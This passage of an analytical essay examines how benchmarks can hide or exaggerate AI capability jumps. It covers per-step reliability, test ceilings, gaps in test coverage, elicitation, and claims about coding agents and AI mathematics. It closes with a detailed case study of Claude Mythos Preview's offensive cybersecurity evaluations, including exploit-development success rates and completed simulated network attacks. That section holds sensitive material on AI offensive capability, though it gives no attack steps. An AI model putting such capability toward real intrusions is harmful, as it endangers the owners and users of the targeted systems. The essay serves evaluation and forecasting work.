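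The timing of these rises was partly random. Models trained from different random starting points learned the same ability at different times, though larger models learned it sooner on average. An average over many training runs would therefore rise smoothly even if the ability appeared abruptly in each one. Developers can afford few runs at the frontier, perhaps only one, so they are likely to see an abrupt jump rather than the smooth average.

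Other recent evidence is less direct. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training, but these include statistics such as word length, which are only distantly related to useful abilities. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cautions that a sudden gain on a task doesn't prove that the model learned one discrete skill, since several partial skills may have combined.

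Scores on whole benchmarks have risen fairly smoothly with training computation. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each amount of training computation. This boundary followed an S-shaped curve. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to open-weight models from one period also fit those from the next, with the share of models below it within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In competition mathematics, the boundary kept moving up, so models reached higher scores with the same amount of computation. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training could raise any of the boundaries. Their results suggest that benchmark totals are more predictable than Wei feared, but these totals may still hide abrupt changes on particular items.

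*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported emergence but not all of it. Researchers don't yet know which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the most useful advice for judging a new claim. A leap is more credible if it persists with a different metric, with a different prompt and when easy and hard items are examined separately, and if someone can find a mechanism behind it.

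### Fifty steps in a row

All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes justified, because some tasks fail if any one step fails. If such a task has 50 steps and a model gets each right with independent probability p, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

| Success on each step | Success on all 50 steps | Chain length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 7.7% | 14 steps |
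| 98% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

On a test of single steps, an improvement from 90% to 98% looks like the last gains before saturation. On the full task, it raises the success rate from about one in 200 attempts to more than one in three. The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, in which a model with accuracy p on each step has probability s of completing a chain of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. They conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress appear to slow while the length of task a model can finish grows exponentially.

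How sudden the change looks also depends on time. Suppose the error rate per step halves every four months. The length of chain a model completes half the time would then double every four months, in line with recent estimates of METR's time horizons. Per-step accuracy would take about nine months to rise from 90% to 98%. The success rate on the full task would take about 18 months to rise from 10% to 90%, and almost exactly as long if the task had 5,000 steps, because a longer chain mainly delays the climb. This example contains no capability jump as defined in months of progress, although a chart of completed tasks would show years near zero followed by a steep rise.

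These figures assume that steps are independent and equally risky. Suppose instead that the model makes all its errors on half of the tasks. At an average of 90% per step, it gets 100% of steps right on the easy tasks and 80% on the hard ones, and completes 50% of all tasks instead of 0.5%. When the average reaches 98%, with 96% on the hard tasks, it completes 56%, so the leap almost disappears even though the averages per step are the same.

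Real results look like a mixture of these cases. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that METR's early data fitted a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time, which implies that the 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was between a sixth and a quarter, so success falls more gradually with task length than a chain of equal steps predicts. This may be because the risk declines as a task goes on, or because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

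*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length can't distinguish between these explanations, and shows how repeated runs can help. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed at one length should equal the chance that a single run succeeds at twice that length. In an older release of METR's data, the results for five leading models suggested that the risk rises during a task. But the same pattern could appear if human working time is a poor guide to the difficulty of some tasks, and in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

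Sinha and colleagues found one reason why risk might rise. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering mostly did not.

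Recovery has the opposite effect. If a model notices and repairs a share r of its errors, its chance of ruining the task at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r), where p is its accuracy per step. A model with 90% accuracy per step that learns to repair four-fifths of its errors completes 36% of 50-step tasks, the same as if its accuracy had risen to 98%. A test that marks only first attempts at single steps would hide a real jump in recovery. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and saw that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

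How much recovery helps depends on the task. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), every model tested, including the largest, had its success rate fall fastest as the task got longer on a cipher task in which one wrong edit spoils everything after it. Coding mistakes are often easier to repair, because the program fails to run and the model can try again.

### Which curve to watch

Smooth and abrupt descriptions of the same system can both be true. In the 50-step example, reliability per step improves steadily while the share of whole tasks completed rises sharply. Which measure to monitor depends on what happens when a step goes wrong.

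If a person checks every step, errors only add the time needed to correct them. Raising reliability from 90% to 98% per step reduces the corrections in a 50-step task from about five to one, and average reliability per step is the right measure. If the model works unattended and one error ruins the result, as in a long laboratory procedure in which no step can be repeated, the right measure is the share of tasks completed. The model is nearly useless for such work at 90% but may be worth a trial at 98%.

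An attacker who can retry freely may succeed even when a single attempt almost always fails. At 90% reliability per step, a single attempt at a 50-step attack succeeds 0.5% of the time, but 100 independent attempts have a 40% chance of at least one success. The attack therefore becomes a threat well before the success rate for single attempts rises sharply, so reliability per step gives defenders a better warning. The 40% is probably too high for real models, because METR found in repeated runs that a model that fails a task once tends to keep failing it. To find the true figure, a defender has to run the model 100 times.

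## Abilities that no existing test measures

Analysts can account for a test's ceiling or break an average into its component scores, but only if someone has collected scores. If an ability falls in a coverage gap, meaning that no test in use measures it, a jump in that ability does not appear in any score. People learn of the jump from users, company records or something a model unexpectedly does.

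### Why tests leave gaps

Test makers prefer tasks that are cheap, short, self-contained and easy for software to mark. Lee points out that real work is often different, because one job depends on another, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the result was good. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, quotes METR's own list of similar differences between its tasks and real ones. Software scores all of METR's tasks, none involves another autonomous agent, and few have a penalty for mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource.

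A test's time limit can decide who looks more capable. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks that both people and AI agents have attempted. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. A two-hour test would have missed the experts' advantage on longer projects, and it would also miss the change if agents caught up.

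Test makers also have to imagine an ability before they can test it. Someone writing a language test in 2018 had little reason to include software repair, because no language model could do it.

An untested ability is probably more likely to lag behind the tested ones than to leap ahead of them, because the tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train on. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Newsroom America reports that this has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. There are exceptions, such as finding unknown flaws in software, where success is easy to confirm but testers had no unsaturated test in the spring of 2026.

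### The price of light

Economists have a similar problem with price indices, which track the cost of a list of goods over time. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) estimated the efficiency of light sources back to Babylonian times and calculated the price of light itself, rather than of candles, gas or electricity. He found that traditional indices had overstated the growth in that price by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the early nineteenth century.

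An ordinary household bulb gives roughly a thousand lumen-hours of light in an hour and a quarter. That much light cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about an eighth of a cent in 1992, a fall by a factor of about 325. Traditional price indices instead showed a rise by a factor of roughly three to five, so their total error is the product of the two factors. Spread over 192 years, that error is less than 4% a year, small enough to escape notice in any single year.

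Much of the error came from the way new products entered the indices. Suppose a unit of light from gas costs 10 cents. The price of gas rises by 20%, and then most homes switch to electric lamps, which give the same light for 2 cents. A statistician starts a new series for electricity and joins it to the old one so that the index doesn't move at the switch. If the price of electricity then also rises by 20%, the index shows a total rise of 44%, although the cost of light has fallen from 10 cents to 2.4. The index leaves out the improvement because all of it happened at the join. If the new product enters late, the index also leaves out any earlier fall in its price.

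AI benchmarks can miss progress in the same way. Suppose that nobody tests models on negotiation, and that over a year the best models go from handling almost no cases well to handling half of them well. Someone then publishes a negotiation benchmark with a top score of 50%. Its chart starts at 50%, so the rise to that level is never recorded. An index also misses the rise if it adds the benchmark without changing its total.

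As with a new version of an index, older models can be run on a new test to reconstruct earlier scores, much as Nordhaus estimated how much light ancient lamps gave. But for some tests there are no useful earlier scores to reconstruct. Nordhaus notes that most of today's consumption includes items that nobody produced in 1800, and some that nobody had conceived of. Light has a price for 1800 because people wanted it then, but air travel has no price for that year. Similarly, AI models have a long record of scores on repairing software, but not on managing thousands of copies of themselves.

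### Abilities that nobody had drawn out

Sometimes a model has an ability and the right test for it exists, but nobody has found out how to make the model use the ability. Researchers call the work of drawing it out "elicitation." Elicitation can make a large difference, as researchers saw in 2022 with chain-of-thought prompting, which made models write out intermediate steps before answering.

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Researchers usually showed a model a few example questions with their answers. Wei's team instead showed it eight examples with the reasoning written out. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, this raised the score of Google's largest PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%, without retraining either model.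 Much smaller models gained little or nothing, so the prompt alone wasn't supplying the ability.

Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then found, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, that even the examples were unnecessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised a GPT-3 model's score on the same test from 10.4% to 40.7%.

On an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1, PaLM's gain is 1.8 units of capability, or more than three years of progress at 0.55 units a year. On a chart of GSM8K scores, the gain would appear when the prompt was discovered, although the model had been able to do the work since its training. An evaluator who used only the standard prompts to rule out a dangerous ability could have underestimated the model by a similar amount.

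When a score jumps after testers let a model write out its reasoning, they can trace the source of the jump by trying the same method on older models. If the older models gain as much as the newest one, the method explains the jump, but if only the newest one gains, something in the model has changed too. This comparison works even though one could reasonably call a model that writes out its reasoning a different system, since it does more computation before it answers.

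When users report a leap that the scores don't show, the prompts may be failing to bring out an ability that a test already covers, or there may be no test for that ability. In 2022, a new benchmark would not have helped, because GSM8K already covered math word problems. If no test covers the ability, changing the prompt won't make it show up in the scores.

### Coding agents in late 2025

Many programmers reported such a leap around the end of 2025 in coding agents, which are models that edit files, run programs and respond to the errors. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in January 2026 that he had done about 80% of his coding by hand or with autocomplete in November, and about 80% through agents in December.

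SWE-bench Verified showed little change. Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, a difference of 18 or 19 tasks out of 500. Faulty items had left little room for higher scores, which partly explains the small gain. But METR's time horizon had more room, and it didn't show a jump either. Lee gives a horizon of three hours for GPT-5, released in August. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would have reached about five and a half hours by late November. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4.9 hours, with a wide margin of error.

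Agents may have improved at something neither test measures, such as understanding what a programmer wants from a vague request. Or their reliability may have risen at the usual pace and crossed the level at which people stop checking every step, which would make them suddenly much more useful without a jump in capability. Better software around the models could have had the same effect.

Usage records don't settle whether coding agents improved suddenly in December. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on work inside the company, found that its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year but used more than $600 worth a day by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A November update under the same title put the daily figure at $2,400 for October. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding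 Agents*, output for the typical research employee had risen 124-fold since December. These figures fit a steady climb through 2026 at least as well as a single leap in December, and heavier use doesn't prove that the agents became more useful.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the company's latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a 2024 model. The survey is evidence of a large change over two years, but it doesn't show when in that period the change happened.

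Some users have also seen less progress than scores suggested. In *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, Romero (2025) relayed a complaint from Dean Valentine, a start-up founder, that new models kept scoring better but had become little more useful since the previous August. This earlier testimony deserves as much weight as the testimony from December 2025 suggesting that scores understated progress.

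The case is fairly good for a leap in usefulness but much weaker for a jump in capability. A fairer test would give the September and November models the same real requests and surrounding software. OpenAI's published success rates can't replace this test because they start in January 2026, after the supposed leap.

### Mathematics without an answer key

Most mathematics benchmarks use problems with known answers, so software can check the model's answers against them. In research the answer is unknown, and the result may be a proof of a hundred pages or more. When GPT-6 Astra answered nearly every question in FrontierMath's top tier, the score showed great skill at hard problems but not whether a model could solve a problem that no mathematician had solved.

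Days later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had done so. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. According to OpenAI's proof, it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, or about a century of agent time. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

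A successful Lean check is strong evidence that the stated theorem follows from its assumptions, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they care about. In the days after the announcement, no one had independently verified the proof. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof to be technically correct, though they had learned little from it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not accepted the proof, but its rules require a two-year wait after publication, so the lack of acceptance is little evidence against the proof.

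How much the system achieved alone is less clear. OpenAI began the effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had solved a related problem. Their result turned out to concern different equations. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that rumours about the proof's origins circulated beforehand and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Experts told NPR that the field had been getting close to an answer. Choosing a problem is part of research, and one that people already expect to be solved soon is a better target than one picked blindly.

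In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and these have had less independent checking. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI's new advisory group confirmed the results, but that mathematicians still need to assess them. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, and that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. It withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat the single-agent claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had attempted, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

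In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, that Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He also reported that Anthropic had since cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A computer can check a proof of either length, but few people would learn much from reading one.

Models can almost certainly do mathematics that they couldn't do a year earlier. Mathematicians told NPR that over the previous six months language models had, for the first time, appeared capable of real results that could lead to new discoveries. Nobody can yet express the gain in months of progress, because that would require earlier models' results on the same problems with the same computing budget. Some of the gain may come from running 10,000 agents at once rather than from a better model. The tests partly captured the advance, since Astra's near-perfect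 score came out in the same week, but they reached their limit at about the time models began to settle open questions.

### When scores run ahead of practice

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues that the main error is the opposite one, that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about tasks their own researchers gave to agents. For each source, he compares the length of task that agents complete without help 80% of the time with the length that benchmarks suggest.

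| Company data | Task length at 80% success | Benchmark-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September report | about 15 minutes | 16 times longer |
| OpenAI, November report, adjusted by Naam | about 16 minutes | 33 times longer |
| Google | about 9 minutes | 41 times longer |

The first row comes from *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and the others from *The Real World vs the Graphs*, both by Naam. He concludes that the gap is large and growing.

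Other evidence supports his view of the problem's size. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The papers' original authors rejected both results. They knew that AI had written the results, which may have influenced their judgement, but the logs also showed that both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

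OpenAI's November figures also show that a coding score may be a poor measure of ability at a particular kind of coding. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Naam's ratios are much less certain than the failures. The benchmark side is mostly extrapolated by assuming that the time horizon doubles with every five ECI points. METR's direct estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours at 80% success. That is 11 times Naam's adjusted figure for OpenAI, though the comparison is between different companies' models at different dates.

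The two sides also measure length differently. METR says its two-hour tasks would take two hours for a new hire or contractor with little knowledge of the project. Naam accepts that an expert might need as little as a tenth of the time, and that difference alone would shrink his ratios of 33 and 41 to about three or four. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible systematic error in METR's human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, which would widen Naam's gap.

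The company data also have weaknesses. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out uncertain outcomes. The tasks also change from month to month, because researchers choose what to delegate. As they learn what agents do well, success rates can rise without any change in the models. Infobae says OpenAI acknowledges that this may explain part of its gains. If researchers give better models harder work, the rates can stay flat even as capability rises.

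Naam's claim of slow growth depends heavily on the 80% threshold. From March to October, success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. A METR-style curve through the middle of these ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is only a little slower than METR's own trend. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, but the difference between the two growth rates is large.

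Impossible requests may explain part of it. If one request in ten is too vague for anyone to fulfil, agents must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Overall success then can't exceed 90%, as on a benchmark with faulty items, and this ceiling affects the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Naam adjusts for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools and finds that his conclusions change little, but the right size for the adjustment is uncertain.

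METR's November study of Anthropic gave a central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Naam replies that economists have traced much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs, and that Anthropic made METR redact the most important evidence. The estimate is also based on a capability index, so the speed-up could be real even if success on messy work lagged behind.

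Even if Naam is right that benchmarks overstate practical ability, they can still miss jumps. A benchmark that always overstated ability by a factor of 30 would still show a jump at the right time, but a benchmark could also overstate ability in September and miss a new ability in October. OpenAI's interviews with its own staff, as Infobae describes them, may contain an early sign of an ability that benchmarks miss. The researchers who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one said his main idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change.

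## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump that some tests showed and others hid

A test ceiling, an averaged score and a gap in test coverage all affected how people judged Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Anthropic announced the general-purpose model on 7 April and said it considered the model too good at attacking computer systems to release publicly. About 40 organisations got access, many through Project Glasswing, an effort to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Over the next two months, analysts estimated that the model's cybersecurity skills were between three weeks and seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

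Anthropic claimed a leap in both vulnerability discovery (finding a flaw in software) and exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack). The evidence is much better for exploit development.

### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Mythos Preview, gives results for Cybench, a set of 40 problems from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into deliberately weak systems to retrieve a hidden text called the flag. Mythos Preview attempted 35 of the problems ten times each and solved all of them every time. Its true success rate on such problems is therefore probably above 92%. Anthropic concluded that the test was no longer informative about frontier models.

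CyberGym left a little more room for improvement. It gives a model rough descriptions of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, and the model has to trigger each one. Mythos Preview scored 83%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

A test on the Firefox web browser showed a much larger jump. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

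According to the system card, Anthropic had turned the earlier experiment into a formal test with 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, so Mythos Preview's success rate was 72%. The target imitated one part of Firefox without the sandbox, which normally confines an attack, or the browser's other outer defences. *against credulous ai hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a write-up that compared 1% with 72% without mentioning the missing defences. Their absence means the result doesn't show that the model could break into a real browser 72% of the time. It is a weaker objection to the comparison between the models, because Opus 4.6 had faced the same kind of weakened target.

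A more serious problem is that almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from, so the 181 successes amount to far fewer than 181 independent pieces of evidence. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Overall, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better with the two flaws removed than with them present. Anthropic suspects it had identified them as promising but spent its time on attacks it couldn't finish.

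The rise from 1% to 72% is also less impressive because nearly every attempt depended on the same two flaws. A model slightly too weak to exploit them would fail almost everywhere, and a slightly stronger one would usually succeed. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz quotes a similar objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks hacking ability had mostly improved steadily. Alexander's example is Cybench, where scores had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months.

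The results of another Anthropic test are harder to explain this way. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they cause, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (full control of the program). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2, one at tier 3, and none higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 combined, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

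Basic crashes rose two- or threefold, while full takeovers went from none to ten. Those ten were on separate, fully patched programs, so a lucky pair of flaws or memory of published fixes can't explain them. This result is the best evidence from April that the ability to develop exploits had jumped, at least relative to Anthropic's earlier models. Its main weakness is that the test belongs to Anthropic and outsiders can't rerun it.

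### The apparent tie with GPT-5.5

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first results in the same month. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. Its lead was smaller on easier tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* noted that the model completed more than 85% of the "apprentice" tasks, about as many as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

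AISI also has two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The average number of steps completed rose more modestly, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt, so the first complete attack was partly a small improvement on an earlier result. Neither model completed the second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system.

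At the end of April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and beaten Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic had expected a rival to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, but OpenAI seemed to have done it in about three weeks.

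Ten attempts are too few to establish a tie. If Mythos Preview's true success rate were 40% and GPT-5.5's were 20%, there would still be about a 40% chance that, in ten attempts each, Mythos Preview would lead by only one success, tie, or fall behind. The capture-the-flag tests had more tasks, but both models solved most of them.

The most careful sceptical analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, appeared in the newsletter Point Estimate in early May. It fits an S-shaped trend to the earlier record scores on each cyber test, calculates how many months ahead of that trend each new model was, and takes the median across tests. Mythos Preview came out 0.75 months ahead and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. Even at the 90th percentile of the uncertainty, Mythos Preview was only 2.6 months ahead. GPT-5.5 was also four to five times cheaper per token, so it might well do more for someone with a fixed budget.

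Point Estimate relied particularly on CyberGym, which had enough earlier results to give a clear trend. Mythos Preview's 83.1% was almost exactly on the trend line and barely above GPT-5.5's 81.8%. The gap between the two models is less than one standard error, even with 1,507 tasks. If the test still had plenty of room for higher scores at 83%, this would be good evidence against a large jump.

The dispute depends partly on whether the test did have room for higher scores. Epoch AI later found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw, and suspected that the practical ceiling was below 95%. The instructions don't make very clear that a model must trigger the described flaw and no other. Frontier models can crash the programs more than 95% of the time, but they get no credit for using a different flaw. If the ceiling were 85%, the 1.3-point gap between the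 models would correspond to a difference in capability about six times as large as it would with a ceiling of 100%, though the gap could still be due to chance.

### A newer version and harder tests

AISI had run its April tests on an early checkpoint, a version saved before the model was finished. Later in May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. The same post reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones three times, one more than Axios had reported.

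Six successes against three is still weak evidence, because two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons with ten runs each. The completions of Cooling Tower strengthen the case, because no other model had completed it.

AISI also tracks an 80% time horizon for cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, and omitting any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above either trend. AISI said it couldn't tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

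AISI also had trouble measuring how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with 100 million on the ranges. GPT-5.5 always completed five of the six, and without the limit it always completed the sixth too. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. A token limit is a sensible way to keep old and new models comparable when there are no harder tasks, but it understates what the best models can do with more tokens. METR had also had too few long tasks, so it could say only that Mythos Preview's general time horizon was at least 16 hours.

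The clearest estimate of the jump comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), which combined about fifteen tests, most of them measuring exploit development, into a single scale called the Cyber-ECI. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

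Epoch says the models had looked equal for two reasons. Many of the tests in the first comparisons were close to saturated, and several results came from the early checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing's partners received on 7 April was much stronger. Point Estimate had taken most of its cyber results from AISI and Microsoft, which had both tested the early checkpoint. Its estimate of 0.75 months was therefore a reasonable reading of the available data, but it applied largely to the weaker checkpoint.

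New tests with more headroom, especially ExploitBench and ExploitGym, contributed much of the difference. ExploitGym contains 898 real flaws that a model must turn into attacks, and its makers estimated that only 60–70% of them allow the required kind of attack. Epoch set the test's ceiling at 65% and found that any value from 50% upwards gave similar results. Another test in the index, CyScenarioBench, requires a complete attack. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for Meta's Muse Spark or Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

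The Cyber-ECI has weaknesses. It combines outside tests with developers' published results for their own models, sometimes under different rules for how many attempts count. In one of the tests whose scores changed most, Mythos Preview successfully attacked all 405 blockchain programs, which thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and accounts of those thefts could have been in its training data. Carlini and colleagues had seen the model refer to published walkthroughs when they asked it to exploit some older Linux flaws. However, Epoch had to leave out the three completions of Cooling Tower because AISI gave no average for that range, and including them would probably have raised the estimate.

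The two models' intervals also overlap. Since Epoch measured both models against the same trend line, an error in the line would shift both estimates together, so the models' order is more certain than the overlap suggests. The evidence that Mythos Preview was the better exploit developer is strong, but its lead could easily be two months or eight months.

A lead of seven months means that the old trend would have reached the same level in early November, close to the low end of Anthropic's forecast of six to 18 months. The size of the lead also depends on the date used for Mythos Preview. Analysts plotted it at its announcement, but plotted other models at their public release. Plotting it two months later would cut the lead to five months. Plotting it at 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using an early version, would lengthen it.

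### Finding flaws

In the spring, no unsaturated public benchmark measured how well models find unknown flaws in source code. Epoch instead looked at the number of high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview. That number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. These counts probably missed most of the flaws that Anthropic had found, because publication lags behind discovery and, in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of those flaws.

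Flaw counts depend on effort as well as skill, and effort rose greatly. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand searches of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found several dozen flaws, including one that was 27 years old. The full $100 million would pay for about 5,000 such campaigns. If the same organisations had spent that much on an older model, their counts would also have risen sharply. Carlini and colleagues say that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked.

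AISLE, a start-up, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This is some evidence that the ability was not new, though recognising a flaw someone has already pointed out may be easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

A scan of curl, a widely audited tool for transferring data, seems to support the sceptics more directly. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports that a third party ran the scan after problems giving the project's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, direct access to the model. The scan found one real vulnerability, of low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. The scan report also described about twenty bugs, fewer than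 earlier AI tools had led him to fix.

But the earlier tools had scanned curl first. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that any current tool could find, and previous scans have removed 95 of them. Even a perfect searcher would then find only five, and would look worse than its predecessors. Stenberg himself notes that the first tools had many more and easier bugs to find. Like a test near its ceiling, curl had few bugs left that could distinguish a good model from a better one. Its results are therefore poor evidence of how much better Mythos Preview was, though they strongly suggest that older tools had become effective.

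Epoch concludes that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that its predecessors were too. It thinks the model's advantage lay more in judging which flaws were serious and in raising fewer false alarms, something both Stenberg and the internet company Cloudflare noticed. Fewer false alarms can save the people who check reports a lot of time. If each report takes an hour to check, raising the share of real ones from one in ten to one in two cuts the time spent per real flaw from ten hours to two. But a count of published flaws would reflect this improvement only if people used the time they saved to find more.

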